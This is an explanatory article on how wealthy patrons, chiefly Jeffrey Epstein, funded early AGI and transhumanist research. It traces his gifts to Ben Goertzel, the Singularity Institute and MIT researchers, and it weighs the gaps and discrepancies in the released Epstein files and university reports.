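# How wealthy private patrons shaped early AGI and transhumanist research

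## Why AGI and life-extension research depended on rich individuals

Between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s, a handful of rich people paid for a good part of the work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), longevity and transhumanism. An AGI is a machine that can learn and reason across the range of tasks people can do. Companies now spend enormous sums trying to build one, but around 2000 it was a fringe aim that most computer scientists avoided. Longevity research aims to slow, stop or reverse ageing itself, not only to treat single diseases. Transhumanism is the broader view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence.

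AGI and life-extension researchers relied on rich patrons who funded research directly or through foundations they controlled. Several were technology entrepreneurs who shared the researchers' hopes. Another patron was Jeffrey Epstein, a New York money manager who pleaded guilty to sex offences in 2008.

### A small field and its organisations

In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, an advocacy and education group that later renamed itself Humanity+. It held conferences and ran a small press but had no laboratory. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The "singularity" is a supposed point at which machines outthink people and technology changes too fast to predict. Yudkowsky first wanted to make it happen sooner, then came to fear that a machine smarter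 than its makers could be dangerous. From 2005 the institute worked on that danger in Silicon Valley. As late as 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had pursued AGI since the 1980s, led the New York start-up Webmind and later OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general reasoning system. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, but Goertzel, in his 2026 public statement *Goertzel vs Epstein*, credits his own 2005 book of that title with popularizing the term. He and his colleagues held their first AGI workshop in 2006 and began an annual conference in 2008.

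The AGI and transhumanist communities overlapped. Yudkowsky published a paper in the proceedings of the 2011 AGI conference. Humanity+ published several of Goertzel's books through its press and passed on some of the money Epstein gave for Goertzel's work.

Longevity research was better established in universities than AGI research, and biologists there had already lengthened the lives of worms and mice. But small charities took on most of the openly transhumanist work, the search for ways to repair or reverse ageing in people. The ageing theorist Aubrey de Grey and the entrepreneur David Gobel set up the best known of these charities, the Methuselah Foundation, in 2003. It offered prizes for long-lived mice.

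### Why public funders and companies stayed away

Governments still funded AI, but its earlier grand promises had disappointed them. Britain cut back university AI after a damning 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, American military funders grew stricter in the same decade, and a commercial boom in rule-based "expert systems" collapsed in the late 1980s. Researchers who stayed in the field learnt to propose narrow tasks with a clear test of success, which funders also preferred. In 2005 DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave $2 million to the team whose driverless car finished a desert course fastest. Proposals to build a general mind had no such test, and they had to get past reviewers from the established field, few of whom thought such projects sensible.

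Business was also an unreliable source of money. Webmind failed in 2001, after the dot-com crash. Goertzel writes that he was struggling to pay the rent for himself, his wife and three children when he met Epstein that year. In 2008 he closed StockMood, which used AI to predict market sentiment, after that autumn's crash. He says he has asked hundreds of sources for AGI money over the decades.

Goertzel has a reason to stress how scarce money was, since scarcity makes it easier to understand why he took Epstein's. Still, the four apartments in Berkeley also suggest that money was scarce. He is less convincing when he puts Noam Chomsky, Marvin Minsky and other famous scientists in the same position because the usual sources did not fully fund them either. Chomsky and Minsky were professors at MIT, so a patron could pay for extras in their work, whereas in 2001 a patron paid for Goertzel's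 post itself.

The US National Institute on Aging had a budget of about $1 billion a year in the mid-2000s, but it spent much of that on Alzheimer's disease and other illnesses of old age, which left less for longevity research. Drug companies had little reason to fill the gap, because the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs for diseases and does not count ageing as one.

The sums patrons gave could be small by the standards of ordinary science. The US National Institutes of Health would pay a single laboratory up to $250,000 a year in direct research costs through its simplified application form. Goertzel estimates that he received about $360,000 in total from Epstein over roughly seventeen years, which a laboratory with that level of funding could spend in a year and a half.

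Public money was sometimes available, but it depended on private donations. The Hong Kong government supported applications of OpenCog but required matching funds, so Goertzel's team could collect the grant only after a private donor had contributed a smaller share.

There were few patrons. Epstein gave money to Goertzel and much more to well-known scientists at Harvard and MIT. Brian and Sabine Atkins gave Yudkowsky the money to start the Singularity Institute. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, helped pay for the institute's Singularity Summit conferences from 2006. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, began donating to the institute in the 2010s. In longevity research, Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle, paid for work on the biology of ageing through his medical foundation from the late 1990s, while Thiel and some smaller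 donors backed de Grey.

### Gifts, grants, contracts and investments

What a patron could demand depended partly on the legal form of the payment. A donor receives no material return for a gift. The donor may restrict the gift to a purpose, which the recipient must respect, but has no right to the results and normally cannot get the money back. Epstein's $100,000 gift to the University of New Mexico in 2001 was restricted to AI research, according to The Brief's *Epstein's $100K UNM AI gift prompts scrutiny over funding ties and limits* (2026), a digest of a Santa Fe New Mexican report. The money went to the university rather than to Goertzel, who notes that the sum included the university's overheads.

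A grant pays for work that a researcher has proposed. The funder chooses among proposals, may pay in instalments and ask for reports, and can stop paying. The researcher decides how to do the work. Grants are not always distinct from gifts, and a private foundation may use either word for the same payment.

Under a contract, the payer is a customer who specifies the work, can refuse to pay if it falls short, and often owns the result. An investor buys part of a company and gets votes, sometimes a board seat, and a share of the price if the company is sold. DeepMind, an AGI company founded in London in 2010, raised its early money from investors.

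The Singularity Institute and Humanity+ were charities with no shares to sell, so their patrons funded them through gifts. Gifts give the funder the least legal control. But a researcher who will need another gift next year has a strong reason to keep the donor happy, and no contract limits what the donor may ask for.

### Epstein's case in dates

- **July 2006.** A Florida grand jury charged Epstein with one state count of soliciting prostitution, after a police investigation in Palm Beach into his abuse of underage girls.
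- **2007.** Federal prosecutors in southern Florida drafted an indictment, then agreed not to pursue it if he pleaded guilty to state charges.
- **June 2008.** He pleaded guilty to soliciting prostitution and to procuring a person under 18 for prostitution. The judge gave him 18 months, of which he served about 13, much of it on work release. A gift from him after this plea is a post-conviction gift.
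- **2011.** New York required him to register as a sex offender at the state's highest level of risk.
- **Early 2015.** New allegations in a Florida court filing drew press coverage around the world. Some charities said they would refuse his money, and New York's attorney general asked why his foundation had not registered in the state.
- **November 2018.** The Miami Herald published an investigation by Julie K. Brown, who had identified about 80 women who said Epstein had abused them.
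- **July and August 2019.** Federal prosecutors in New York charged him with sex trafficking in a sealed indictment of 2 July, and federal agents arrested him on 6 July. He died in jail on 10 August, and the city's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide.

Goertzel recalls that Epstein's 2008 sentence was "not really big-time headline news", and says he believed Epstein's story that political enemies had framed him. He now says his failure to check was a mistake. Checking would not have been hard, because the Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, had reported in September 2006 that Harvard would keep its gift from Epstein after the Florida charge.

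### The evidence and its limits

The most reliable figures come from MIT and Harvard, which each published a report on Epstein's money in 2020. The lawyers who prepared the reports could search emails and gift records, but each university was investigating itself and looked only at its own accounts.

Tax filings are less complete. An American private foundation must list its grants in a public annual return, but the public copy of a return from a charity such as Humanity+ shows how much it took in without naming the donors. The last filing on record for the Jeffrey Epstein VI Foundation, his best-known vehicle, dates from 2002 and lists assets of $13.4 million. Epstein's own publicity is misleading because he exaggerated. He claimed donations to the Metropolitan Museum of Art between 2010 and 2012, but the museum said it had received no major gift from him.

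Recipients' statements contain details that nobody else has, but they also need checking. Goertzel says he rebuilt his list of payments mostly from his emails in the released files, so the list is not independent of those files. In his summary, he dates about $100,000 of the $360,000 to after the 2008 sentence, but the payments he itemises for 2009 to 2016 total about $260,000.

The largest body of evidence is the Epstein files, the records that the US Justice Department has released under the *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2025). The Act, which President Trump signed on 19 November 2025, gave the Attorney General thirty days to publish all the department's unclassified records on Epstein in searchable form. It covers records on academic and nonprofit bodies, including research institutions, with known or alleged ties to his trafficking or financial networks. Officials may withhold victims'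 personal details, child sexual abuse material, images of death or physical abuse, anything that would jeopardise an active investigation, and properly classified papers, but they may not withhold records to spare a public figure embarrassment.

The Department of Justice released some of the files in December but missed the deadline for releasing all of them, according to WHYY's *Justice Department says it's releasing 3 million pages*. On 30 January 2026 it published over three million more pages, bringing the total to nearly 3.5 million. EpsteinWiki's *Epstein Files Release Tracker*, a volunteer project, cites the department's July 2026 court filing in putting the pages still withheld at about 2.5 million. The department says the pages it left out were duplicates, legally privileged, exempt under the Act or unrelated to the cases.

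The courts have not settled the matter. In June 2026, a federal judge told the Justice Department to hand over more Epstein records or explain why not, and it declined to release them (ABC News, *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate*, 2026). In November, it appealed an order to publish handwritten FBI interview notes (Jana, *Justice Department Appeals Order to Release Epstein FBI Interview Notes*, 2026).

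CBS News' *What's missing from the Epstein files?*, an investigation from June 2026, identified numerous gaps in the release. Most of the released emails come from an account that dates from 2008, and messages from older accounts are largely absent, according to Feedbagel's *DOJ Withholding Older Epstein Emails That Could Reveal Connections to Trump*, a summary of the CBS analysis. The emails therefore document Epstein's gifts after his conviction much more fully than his earlier ones. The university's own paperwork is better evidence for the New Mexico gift of 2001.

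The rest of the collection needs similar care. Investigators gathered the papers for criminal cases and an inquiry into Epstein's death, not to audit his philanthropy, so a gift's absence from the files is weak evidence that he never made it. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) describes documents out of chronological order and inconsistent redactions. The Justice Department says it did not redact prominent people, yet OPB found a news photograph of Trump with a black box over his face. The department also warns that the release may include fakes, because it published whatever the public had sent to the FBI.

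The Justice Department's February 2026 letter to Congress about the Epstein files listed more than 300 prominent people, but ABC News' *DOJ sends letter to Congress defending redactions in Epstein files* (2026) pointed out that inclusion is not evidence of wrongdoing. Likewise, taking Epstein's money or appearing in his correspondence does not show that a scientist had any part in his crimes.

Emails in which a researcher asks for money and receives a warm reply are evidence of a promise at most. Confirming a payment requires a bank record, a receipt, a letter of thanks for money already received, or the recipient's own confirmation. Patrons can give far less than they promise. Epstein's foundation pledged $30 million to Harvard in 2003, but the university received $6.5 million. Goertzel worked out a way to give AI systems an adapted version of children's IQ tests, a subject Epstein was keen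 on, but nobody ever funded it.

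## Gifts to a single researcher: Jeffrey Epstein and Ben Goertzel

Goertzel's dealings with Epstein are the best-documented case of a patron paying for AGI research. Goertzel published a list of the payments in February 2026, the Justice Department has released years of his emails to Epstein, and in October 2026 the University of New Mexico produced its letters about the earliest gift. These records are consistent on most points, but some of the discrepancies are large.

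Two mutual friends in New York introduced Epstein and Goertzel in 2001. One was a cognitive scientist who had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, the other a computer scientist whom Epstein had funded. Epstein and Goertzel first met alone in one of Epstein's offices, where Epstein asked why Goertzel had not already found good funding if his work was so great. Goertzel recalls that this made him uncomfortable, but that Epstein asked deeper questions about AGI than most of the potential funders he was seeing at the time. He says they later met a few times in New York and twice in Florida, always in an office or home office, and that he never visited Epstein's island or flew on his plane. Mycroft reviewed nearly 800 pages of the files for the South China Morning Post article *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong* and writes that no evidence connects Goertzel with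 Epstein's illegal acts.

### The payments, year by year

Goertzel says his list might be slightly off in some details. It runs as follows.

| Year | Amount | Purpose | Channel Goertzel names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $100,000 | One-year research fellowship | University of New Mexico |
| 2009 | $2,000 | Videographer | Singularity Institute |
| 2009 | $10,000 | Conference sponsorship | None |
| 2009 | About $50,000 | Six months' work on a book | None |
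| 2011 | $10,000 | AGI work | Humanity+ |
| 2013 | $30,000 | Not stated | Humanity+ |
| 2013 | $20,000 | Matching funds for a Hong Kong grant | None |
| 2014 | $45,000 | Matching funds for a Hong Kong grant | None |
| 2014 | $25,000 | AI laboratory in Ethiopia | None |
| 2015 | $35,000 | Matching funds for a Hong Kong grant | None |
| 2015 | $30,000 | Analysis of data for longevity research | None |
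| 2016 | $3,000 | Conference drinks and snacks | None |
| **Total** | **$360,000** | | |

The payments Goertzel lists add up to the total he gives, but those dated after Epstein's 2008 sentencing don't add up to the $100,000 he says came after it. He may have swapped the figures for before and after. On his list, 72% of the money came in gifts after the conviction, and the New Mexico fellowship is the only payment from before Epstein went to jail.

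Some of the smaller entries in Goertzel's list could be off by a few thousand dollars. Epstein Exposed's *Ben Goertzel*, an AI-written dossier on the released documents, quotes Epstein's reply to a forwarded message from Goertzel, apparently about $2,000 for school lectures. Epstein, who was still serving his Florida sentence, wrote "Send 5k" on 30 April 2009. Goertzel lists no $5,000 payment that year.

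The Ethiopian money went to iCog Labs in Addis Ababa. On a flight there in August 2014, Goertzel wrote notes on the laboratory for an article that Epstein's foundation was preparing. Goertzel now says Epstein was interested in the laboratory largely because he wanted to issue a press release about funding AI in Africa.

The $30,000 for longevity research paid for analysis of public medical datasets and bio-ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of biological terms that software can process. Epstein also gave the team access to servers at a private school in the Virgin Islands. Goertzel's programmers spent some time configuring the machines but never used them, which he blames on the school's system administrator.

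### What the New Mexico letters settle

The university's records confirm the first line of the table. The $100,000 came from Epstein's C.O.U.Q. Foundation, which was separate from the better-known Jeffrey Epstein VI Foundation, according to EpsteinWiki's (2026) summary of reporting by the Santa Fe New Mexican. The university at first told the newspaper that it had found no relevant records, but later found the donation. Its file contains the gift letter and letters of thanks, and the university said the money was for its Computer Science Department, as The Brief reports. New Mexico, where Epstein owned a ranch, now has a truth commission investigating his presence in the state.

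The letters also help correct an error that would add $100,000 to the total. In July 2019 the New York Times reported, based on Goertzel's résumé, that Epstein's foundation had given $100,000 to pay the salary of Goertzel, "vice chairman of Humanity Plus". Epstein Exposed took this to mean that Epstein had paid him a salary for that post, but the newspaper was more likely giving the position he held in 2019. His résumé lists an Epstein grant from 2001, according to EpsteinWiki's *Ben Goertzel*, and the transhumanist association had not yet taken the name Humanity+ then. The salary and the New Mexico fellowship are almost certainly the same money.

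### Hong Kong's 10% rule

Goertzel lived in Hong Kong for part of the 2010s, and the city's government paid for much of OpenCog's work there, at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The grants depended on matching funds. Goertzel explained the rule to Epstein in an email of 17 November 2013, *Publicity, funding, book published, AGI, etc*, and the procedure went like this:

1. Goertzel won approval for a project. In late 2013 he had one grant for 2013–2014, aimed at robotics, and had just secured another for 2014–2015, for software that could hold a conversation in ordinary language.
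2. Private donors had to supply 10% of the money by a deadline. For the two overlapping grants, Goertzel needed $45,000 by the end of 2013.
3. Goertzel looked for a donor. He wrote to Epstein six weeks before the deadline, reminded him of the $20,000 he had given the year before, and said that his only other ready source was the small pension fund from his university days.
4. The government put up the remaining 90%. If $45,000 was the whole private share, the government's part was $405,000 and the full budget $450,000.

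The machine-read text of the email gives this payment as "545K", but Goertzel's 2026 list gives it as $45,000, and scanning software easily mistakes a dollar sign for a 5. Goertzel expected to have ten programmers working on OpenCog in Hong Kong the following year.

Mycroft counts at least US$113,000 from Epstein between 2010 and 2015 and at least HK$8.9 million in government grants (about US$1.14 million at HK$7.8 to the US dollar). The grants were roughly three times everything on Goertzel's list. If the HK$8.9 million is only the government's nine-tenths, the private tenth would be about US$127,000, and Epstein would have paid 89% of it. If it includes the private share, that share is about US$114,000, and Epstein covered practically all of it. Both of Mycroft's figures are minimums, so these shares are not exact, but on either reading Epstein was nearly the only private donor behind the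 grants.

Goertzel's own matching payments of $20,000, $45,000 and $35,000 total $100,000. Under the 10% rule, they would bring in $900,000 of government money, or about HK$7 million, HK$1.9 million less than Mycroft found.

The most likely reason for the gap is that Goertzel's list leaves out or mislabels some early payments. It shows no matching money before 2013, yet EpsteinWiki reports him saying that Epstein supplied matching money every year from 2010, usually through Humanity+. The $10,000 he lists for 2011, which came through Humanity+ for "AGI work", may have been one of those payments, and adding it brings the total to $110,000. His dates also conflict, since his 2013 email puts the $20,000 gift in 2012 and his list puts it in 2013. It is unclear whether Epstein paid the full US$113,000, because Mycroft writes in one place that Epstein "committed" the money and in another that he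 "provided" it. Goertzel has confirmed receiving $100,000 of it.

The government grants were public money and do not belong in any total of Epstein's giving, but they make his gifts more important than their size suggests. Goertzel calls the funding "far from a major patronage", which is fair for the $3,000 of drinks and snacks but understates the importance of a $45,000 cheque that released $405,000 in grants. It is unclear whether someone else would have written that cheque. Goertzel told Epstein that he had no ready alternative, but people asking for money tend to say that. He had spent years approaching other possible donors, and the files do not show how hard he tried them in 2013.

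The rule was also a poor test of outside demand for the research, if the government meant it as one. One rich man with a personal interest in AGI could satisfy it year after year, even if no company wanted the software.

### Money through other people's charities

Hardly any of the payments whose route Goertzel identifies went directly to him. The money passed through a university or a charity, which is normal because American tax law makes it simpler for a private foundation to give to a public charity than to an individual or a foreign group. This makes the gifts harder to trace, because a foundation's accounts list the charity that received the cheque, and a reader can easily mistake it for the real beneficiary.

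Epstein's money reached Goertzel most regularly through Humanity+, where Goertzel was vice chairman. Goertzel names it as the channel for $40,000, and the total would be $140,000 if all the Hong Kong matching money also went through it. EpsteinWiki does not suggest that Humanity+ misused any money, but a charity is badly placed to ask hard questions about a donor when its vice chairman needs the donor's money.

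The files also mention two larger sums alongside Goertzel's name, but neither should be counted in his total. In December 2014 Epstein's circle discussed a $300,000 gift, but Epstein's accountant said it did not proceed, and a draft letter about it is unsigned. In 2016 Epstein approved $150,000 for Humanity+, but EpsteinWiki found that this arose from plans to sponsor a visa and salary for Joscha Bach, another AI researcher whom Epstein supported.

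### The Singularity Institute's $50,000

Epstein's C.O.U.Q. Foundation reportedly paid $50,000 to the Singularity Institute in 2009. This was very probably the book money on Goertzel's list, although it could be mistaken for a gift towards Yudkowsky's work on the dangers of AI.

On 25 August 2009, about a month after Epstein left jail, Goertzel emailed him describing what he could do that autumn with research funding. He said that by the end of October he would finish a book on machine reasoning about time and space, and some papers connecting his AI design to Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of general intelligence. In November and December he would rework an online manual for OpenCog into a complete draft of a larger book on how to build an AGI, while continuing to lead OpenCog. According to EpsteinWiki, Epstein agreed in September to provide $50,000 for the book work.

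Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research at the time and signed his emails to Epstein with that title. The institute had also taken the $2,000 for the videographer. Yudkowsky, writing from memory, has said that in 2009 the institute was the fiscal sponsor of an open-source project that got $50,000 from Epstein. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that accepts tax-deductible donations for a project that lacks tax-exempt status. OpenCog was open-source and the book explained its design, so "the open-source project" and "the book" could easily refer to the same payment.

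The amount, the year and the people all match. The only detail that fits poorly is that Goertzel names the institute as the channel for the videographer's $2,000 but not for the $50,000, a sum he says he does not recall exactly. A bank record would show whether there were one or two payments of $50,000. If there were two, Epstein's total for Goertzel's work would rise to about $410,000.

Yudkowsky says that nobody at the institute noticed Epstein's name in 2009, and that the staff did not treat the money as coming from a major donor because it was not for the institute itself. That is plausible for money that only passed through the institute, though $50,000 was a lot for an organisation of that size. The charity evaluator GiveWell's notes of a conversation with the institute (2011) put the salary of the institute's chief operating officer at around $50,000 a year and Yudkowsky's at $80,000.

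The institute dealt with Epstein again in 2016, by which time it was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Rob Bensinger, who worked on its communications, said in 2019 that Epstein had approached it in 2016 looking for organisations to fund, and that it decided against pursuing the option. According to Yudkowsky's later account, Epstein asked for a call during a fundraiser, and Yudkowsky tried without much success to explain to him why it is hard to make a powerful AI do what people want. Colleagues told Yudkowsky that Epstein then offered $300,000 and that they turned him down after looking into him, though Yudkowsky stresses that he had not checked the records. In 2009 the institute had accepted a sixth of that amount without looking into the donor.

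### The robot toddler and other requests

Goertzel asked Epstein for far more than he got. While in New York for the 2009 Singularity Summit, he offered to bring two colleagues to see Epstein: Cassio Pennachin, his chief collaborator on AI, and Itamar Arel, an AGI researcher at the University of Tennessee. The four men talked on 6 October. In his thank-you note the next day, *AGI, expert reviewers, etc* (2009), Goertzel praised Epstein's questions and regretted that he had again left without showing any demonstrations, though he had virtual dogs and language software ready on his laptop. He also promised to find the expert "reviewers / endorsers" Epstein had asked for to vouch for the scientists. Goertzel admits that he did not check on Epstein in the same way.

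In March 2010 Goertzel and Arel prepared a $3 million proposal for the Jeffrey Epstein VI Foundation to build a "robotic AGI toddler". The proposal, as quoted by Epstein Exposed, aimed for an AGI with "the rough general intelligence of a human 3-4 year old child", which would control characters in virtual worlds and humanoid robots. Arel was to lead the project and contribute DeSTIN, a system he had developed with graduate students at Tennessee for recognising patterns in images, such as faces. The plan drew on a 2008 workshop in Knoxville where he and Goertzel had discussed the abilities a humanlike AI would need. Goertzel also suggested several hundred thousand dollars more for Arel's research assistants.

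Epstein does not seem to have paid for any of this. Goertzel lists no money from Epstein for 2010, and $3 million is more than eight times what he says he received from him in total. Epstein Exposed calls DeSTIN "Epstein-funded" in one passage, but it cites no payment and describes the document as a proposal.

A more modest version went ahead, mostly on public money. The Hong Kong grant for 2013–2014 was for robotics, and the project began with a toddler-like robot from Hanson Robotics, according to a November 2013 announcement copied in *Jeffrey Epstein has/had a position (Financial Support) at OpenCog Foundation*, a page on LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections. The announcement credited Epstein with backing the group. But Goertzel told Epstein that month that people kept congratulating him on his windfall, and he had to disappoint them because there had been no big Epstein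 funding "yet".

After 2001, Epstein's largest single payment toward Goertzel's work was the $50,000 for the book, and most of the others covered a specific bill that was due soon. In 2014, according to Epstein Exposed, Goertzel proposed that Epstein fund a $50 million scholarship programme in Israel. On 31 March 2016, Goertzel sent him slides and a budget for a three-year OpenCog initiative, but the only payment he lists for that year is for conference refreshments. In 2017 he offered Epstein an opportunity in SingularityNET, his new company for running AI services on a blockchain, and he lists no payment for that either. The two had also discussed using AI to trade on financial markets, an old interest of Goertzel's, but never started work.

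The book took much longer than the six months Epstein had paid for. Goertzel sent him the draft of *Engineering General Intelligence* on 20 September 2013, a day after sending it to the publisher, and thanked him for help that had enabled him to work out its ideas. The two volumes came out in 2014, with an acknowledgement of Epstein's "visionary funding". Goertzel now says that Epstein's suggestions never influenced his research.

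### What Goertzel knew, and how he explains it

Goertzel knew in 2008 that Epstein had gone to jail, but a few phone calls from Epstein persuaded him that Epstein had been framed. Goertzel was going through a divorce and trying to shield his three children, while the financial crisis was wrecking his small companies. He was also reassured that Marvin Minsky and Noam Chomsky, both heroes of his, still accepted Epstein. Epstein once introduced him to Ehud Barak, the former Israeli prime minister, and Goertzel reasoned that a man with such friends might well have political enemies.

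These reasons are weaker for 2015. In January of that year, newspapers around the world were reporting the new allegations against Epstein, and Goertzel was asking him for another US$25,000, according to Mycroft. In an email to Epstein, Goertzel called the headlines about him and Prince Andrew a "moronic media shitstorm" and guessed that whatever had happened was "an occurrence among reasonably mature people who mutually consented". Mycroft paraphrases Goertzel as saying that this was possibly so, but Goertzel's own quotation of the email has the word "surely".

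The email shows that Goertzel had seen the accusations against Epstein and dismissed them without checking, but not that he knew Epstein had abused anyone. His theory about consenting adults also contradicted Epstein's 2008 guilty plea, which involved a person under 18. Goertzel's 2026 statement that he "was not in the know" about the crimes is therefore true only in the narrow sense that he did not believe the accusations he had heard.

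According to EpsteinWiki, the two men stayed in touch until 2018. After Epstein's arrest in 2019, Goertzel told the New York Times that he found what he was reading "pretty disturbing". In his 2026 statement he says he feels "disgusted and very deeply regretful" at having been part of Epstein's respectable front, and that in hindsight he would not have dealt with Epstein or taken his money. He describes Epstein as a master manipulator and a researcher short of funds as a perfect target for him, but takes "full ownership" of his own failure to look into the case.

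He dates that mistake to 2008. On his own list, Epstein gave him another $65,000 in 2015 and $3,000 in 2016.

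## Paying for posts and programmes inside universities: MIT and Harvard

Goertzel worked mostly at the edges of universities, and Epstein paid his bills one at a time. Epstein's support at MIT and Harvard was more lasting. At MIT's Media Lab he subsidised a researcher of his own choosing, and at Harvard he funded a programme with its own director and offices. Only a small part of his gifts to the two universities went to AI.

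### How a donor puts a person or a programme into a university

The simplest university gift pays for a project, such as an experiment or another year's funding for a student. The professor running it already has a job, so when the money runs out, the project ends but the professor remains employed.

Paying for a post gives the donor some say in who fills it, though little in the case of tenured professorships, because search committees and outside referees decide who gets them. But laboratories also employ research fellows on short contracts, usually paid from grants and gifts that the head of the laboratory has raised. Money is often the main obstacle to hiring a fellow, so a donor who wants someone hired can introduce the candidate to the head of the laboratory, offer to cover the salary, and send the university a gift restricted to that person's work.

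When a donor pays for a post, the university still appoints and employs the fellow, who gets a desk and the right to use the university's name. But when the money runs low, somebody has to ask the donor for more, so the job depends on one person's goodwill.

Founding a programme costs far more than funding a post. The donor pays for a director, staff and offices for some years, and the university provides its name and students. A university can also use the promise of a new programme to recruit a professor from elsewhere, in which case the gift affects a permanent appointment. Once the founding money is spent, the director must find another donor or go back to the first.

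An endowment avoids that problem. The university invests the gift and spends only part of the return, commonly 4% or 5% of the endowment annually, so a $4 million endowment could pay up to $200,000 a year towards a professor's salary indefinitely. The donor also has little left to bargain with, since he has already handed over all the money. In 2016 Joi Ito, the Media Lab's director, suggested that Epstein endow a chair named after Marvin Minsky, but Epstein never did.

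### Ten gifts to MIT

In September 2019, after Jeffrey Epstein's death, MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate its ties to him. For their *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, Braceras, Chunias and Martin (2020) drew on 73 interviews with 59 people and more than 610,000 emails and other documents. They had less access to private email accounts, text messages and deleted emails. They counted ten gifts from Epstein between 2002 and 2017, totalling $850,000. Nine of them, worth $750,000, came after his conviction.

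| Date | Amount | Whose work it supported | AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $100,000 | Marvin Minsky | Yes |
| June 2012 | $50,000 | Seth Lloyd | No, mainly quantum physics |
| December 2012 | $50,000 | Seth Lloyd | No, mainly quantum physics |
| May 2013 | $100,000 | Joi Ito, to spend as he chose | No set purpose |
| November 2013 | $150,000 | Joscha Bach | Yes |
| July 2014 | $50,000 | Joscha Bach | Yes |
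| September 2014 | $100,000 | Joscha Bach | Yes |
| 2015 and 2017 (two gifts) | $125,000 | Neri Oxman | No, design and materials |
| June 2017 | $125,000 | Seth Lloyd | No, mainly quantum physics |
| **Total** | **$850,000** | | **$400,000 for AI** |

The July 2014 figure is Bach's $300,000 minus the other two gifts. AI research received 47% of the money, and three-quarters of that supported Bach's work.

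Ito met Epstein at a conference in February 2013, and three months later Epstein gave the $100,000 for Ito's discretionary fund without being asked. Three MIT vice-presidents who knew of Epstein's conviction decided to keep the money and to accept further small, anonymous gifts. Ito introduced Epstein to Oxman, a designer and associate professor at the Media Lab, on campus in October 2015. In February 2019 the Media Lab's staff turned down what would have been an eleventh gift, $25,000 that Epstein had earlier given to Arizona State University.

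Epstein also invested $250,000 in a company set up to commercialise MIT technology and $1 million in a private fund that Ito managed. Together, these investments exceeded his donations to MIT. Ito told the investigators that both sums were in escrow and that he was trying to return them.

Epstein also planned a gift to MIT that was never made. According to The Tech's *Epstein’s ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026), a trust he drew up in 2014 named MIT as a third contingent beneficiary. Any money that reached MIT was to form "The Jeffrey E. Epstein Fund" and pay for student financial aid. By 2014, MIT was accepting his gifts on condition that he kept quiet about them.

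### Minsky's gift and the 2002 conference

Minsky helped found AI as a field in the 1950s and co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. Four years before his first arrest, Epstein gave $100,000 for Minsky's research. The money came from the C.O.U.Q. Foundation, which had paid for Goertzel's New Mexico fellowship the year before. In the year of the gift, Minsky and Epstein also organised an AI conference away from the MIT campus.

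The two-day meeting took place in April 2002 on St Thomas, in the US Virgin Islands, close to Epstein's private island. Minsky, his student Push Singh and the philosopher Aaron Sloman published the resulting paper, *The St. Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, in AI Magazine in 2004. They argued that most AI researchers had given up trying to build machines with common sense, and that each had instead developed one technique that did well on one kind of problem and badly on nearly everything else. They thought a machine with humanlike common sense would need several ways of representing knowledge, drawing conclusions and learning, plus a design that let it switch between them when one failed. They thanked Epstein for supporting the meeting.

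Minsky's work was AGI research in all but name, at a time when few funders would pay for it. Epstein probably spent more on it than the $100,000 he gave MIT for Minsky's research, because the conference took place elsewhere. Braceras and colleagues found no later gift from him to MIT for Minsky's work.

### Lloyd's test gifts

Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering and physics, met Epstein at a dinner in 2004. In 2005 or 2006 Epstein gave him $60,000 for his research, which Lloyd deposited in his personal bank account without telling MIT. The $850,000 total therefore excludes this gift. Lloyd stayed friends with Epstein after the conviction and visited him at his Florida office while Epstein was serving his sentence. Lloyd told the investigators that he believed he could be part of Epstein's rehabilitation.

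By 2012 other universities were refusing Epstein's money, and he decided to test whether MIT would take it. He emailed Lloyd that he would send two payments of $50,000 "to see if the line jingles". Lloyd told MIT's staff that a donation was coming but gave them only the name of Epstein's assistant. A week later the assistant named Epstein when MIT asked her for a letter, but the official handling the gift had never heard of him. MIT's president, Rafael Reif, then signed a standard letter of thanks, one of about 500 he signed each year. MIT's fundraising office discovered Epstein's criminal record during routine research that November, but it did not alert senior managers and let the December payment through.

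In 2016 Lloyd asked Epstein for money towards a sabbatical, and in June 2017 Epstein told his accountant to send MIT $125,000. This time Lloyd told MIT who the donor was.

Lloyd is best known for his work on quantum computers. He has also worked on quantum methods for machine learning, but he was not an AGI researcher. Even so, by August 2014 one of Epstein's websites listed Lloyd and Minsky among the leading AI researchers Epstein sponsored, along with "Joscha Bach in Berlin". Bach was by then at the Media Lab, where Epstein was subsidising his salary.

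### Joscha Bach's post at the Media Lab

Bach, a German cognitive scientist, was already part of the small AGI community. His program MicroPsi modelled a mind in which needs and emotions steer reasoning. He presented a paper at the first AGI conference in 2008, and in 2012 he co-wrote an article with Goertzel and Itamar Arel on the abilities a human-level AI would need.

His case closely fits the pattern of a donor paying for a post:

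1. In 2013 Epstein introduced Bach to Ito.
2. The Media Lab hired Bach as a research fellow. Braceras and colleagues concluded that it did so "in large part because Epstein subsidized the cost".
3. In November 2013 Epstein gave MIT $150,000 for Bach's research, and in July 2014 he gave another $50,000.
4. In September 2014 the account was running out. Ito wrote to Epstein that he needed another $100,000 to extend Bach's contract for a year, and Epstein agreed within ten minutes, according to Axios' *How Jeffrey Epstein supported Harvard after his conviction* (2019).

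Bach had a doctorate and a book with Oxford University Press, so he was a plausible candidate on his merits, but MIT's lawyers, who had read the Media Lab's emails, judged that Epstein's $300,000 subsidy was a major factor in the decision to hire him. That was 40% of everything Epstein gave MIT after his conviction.

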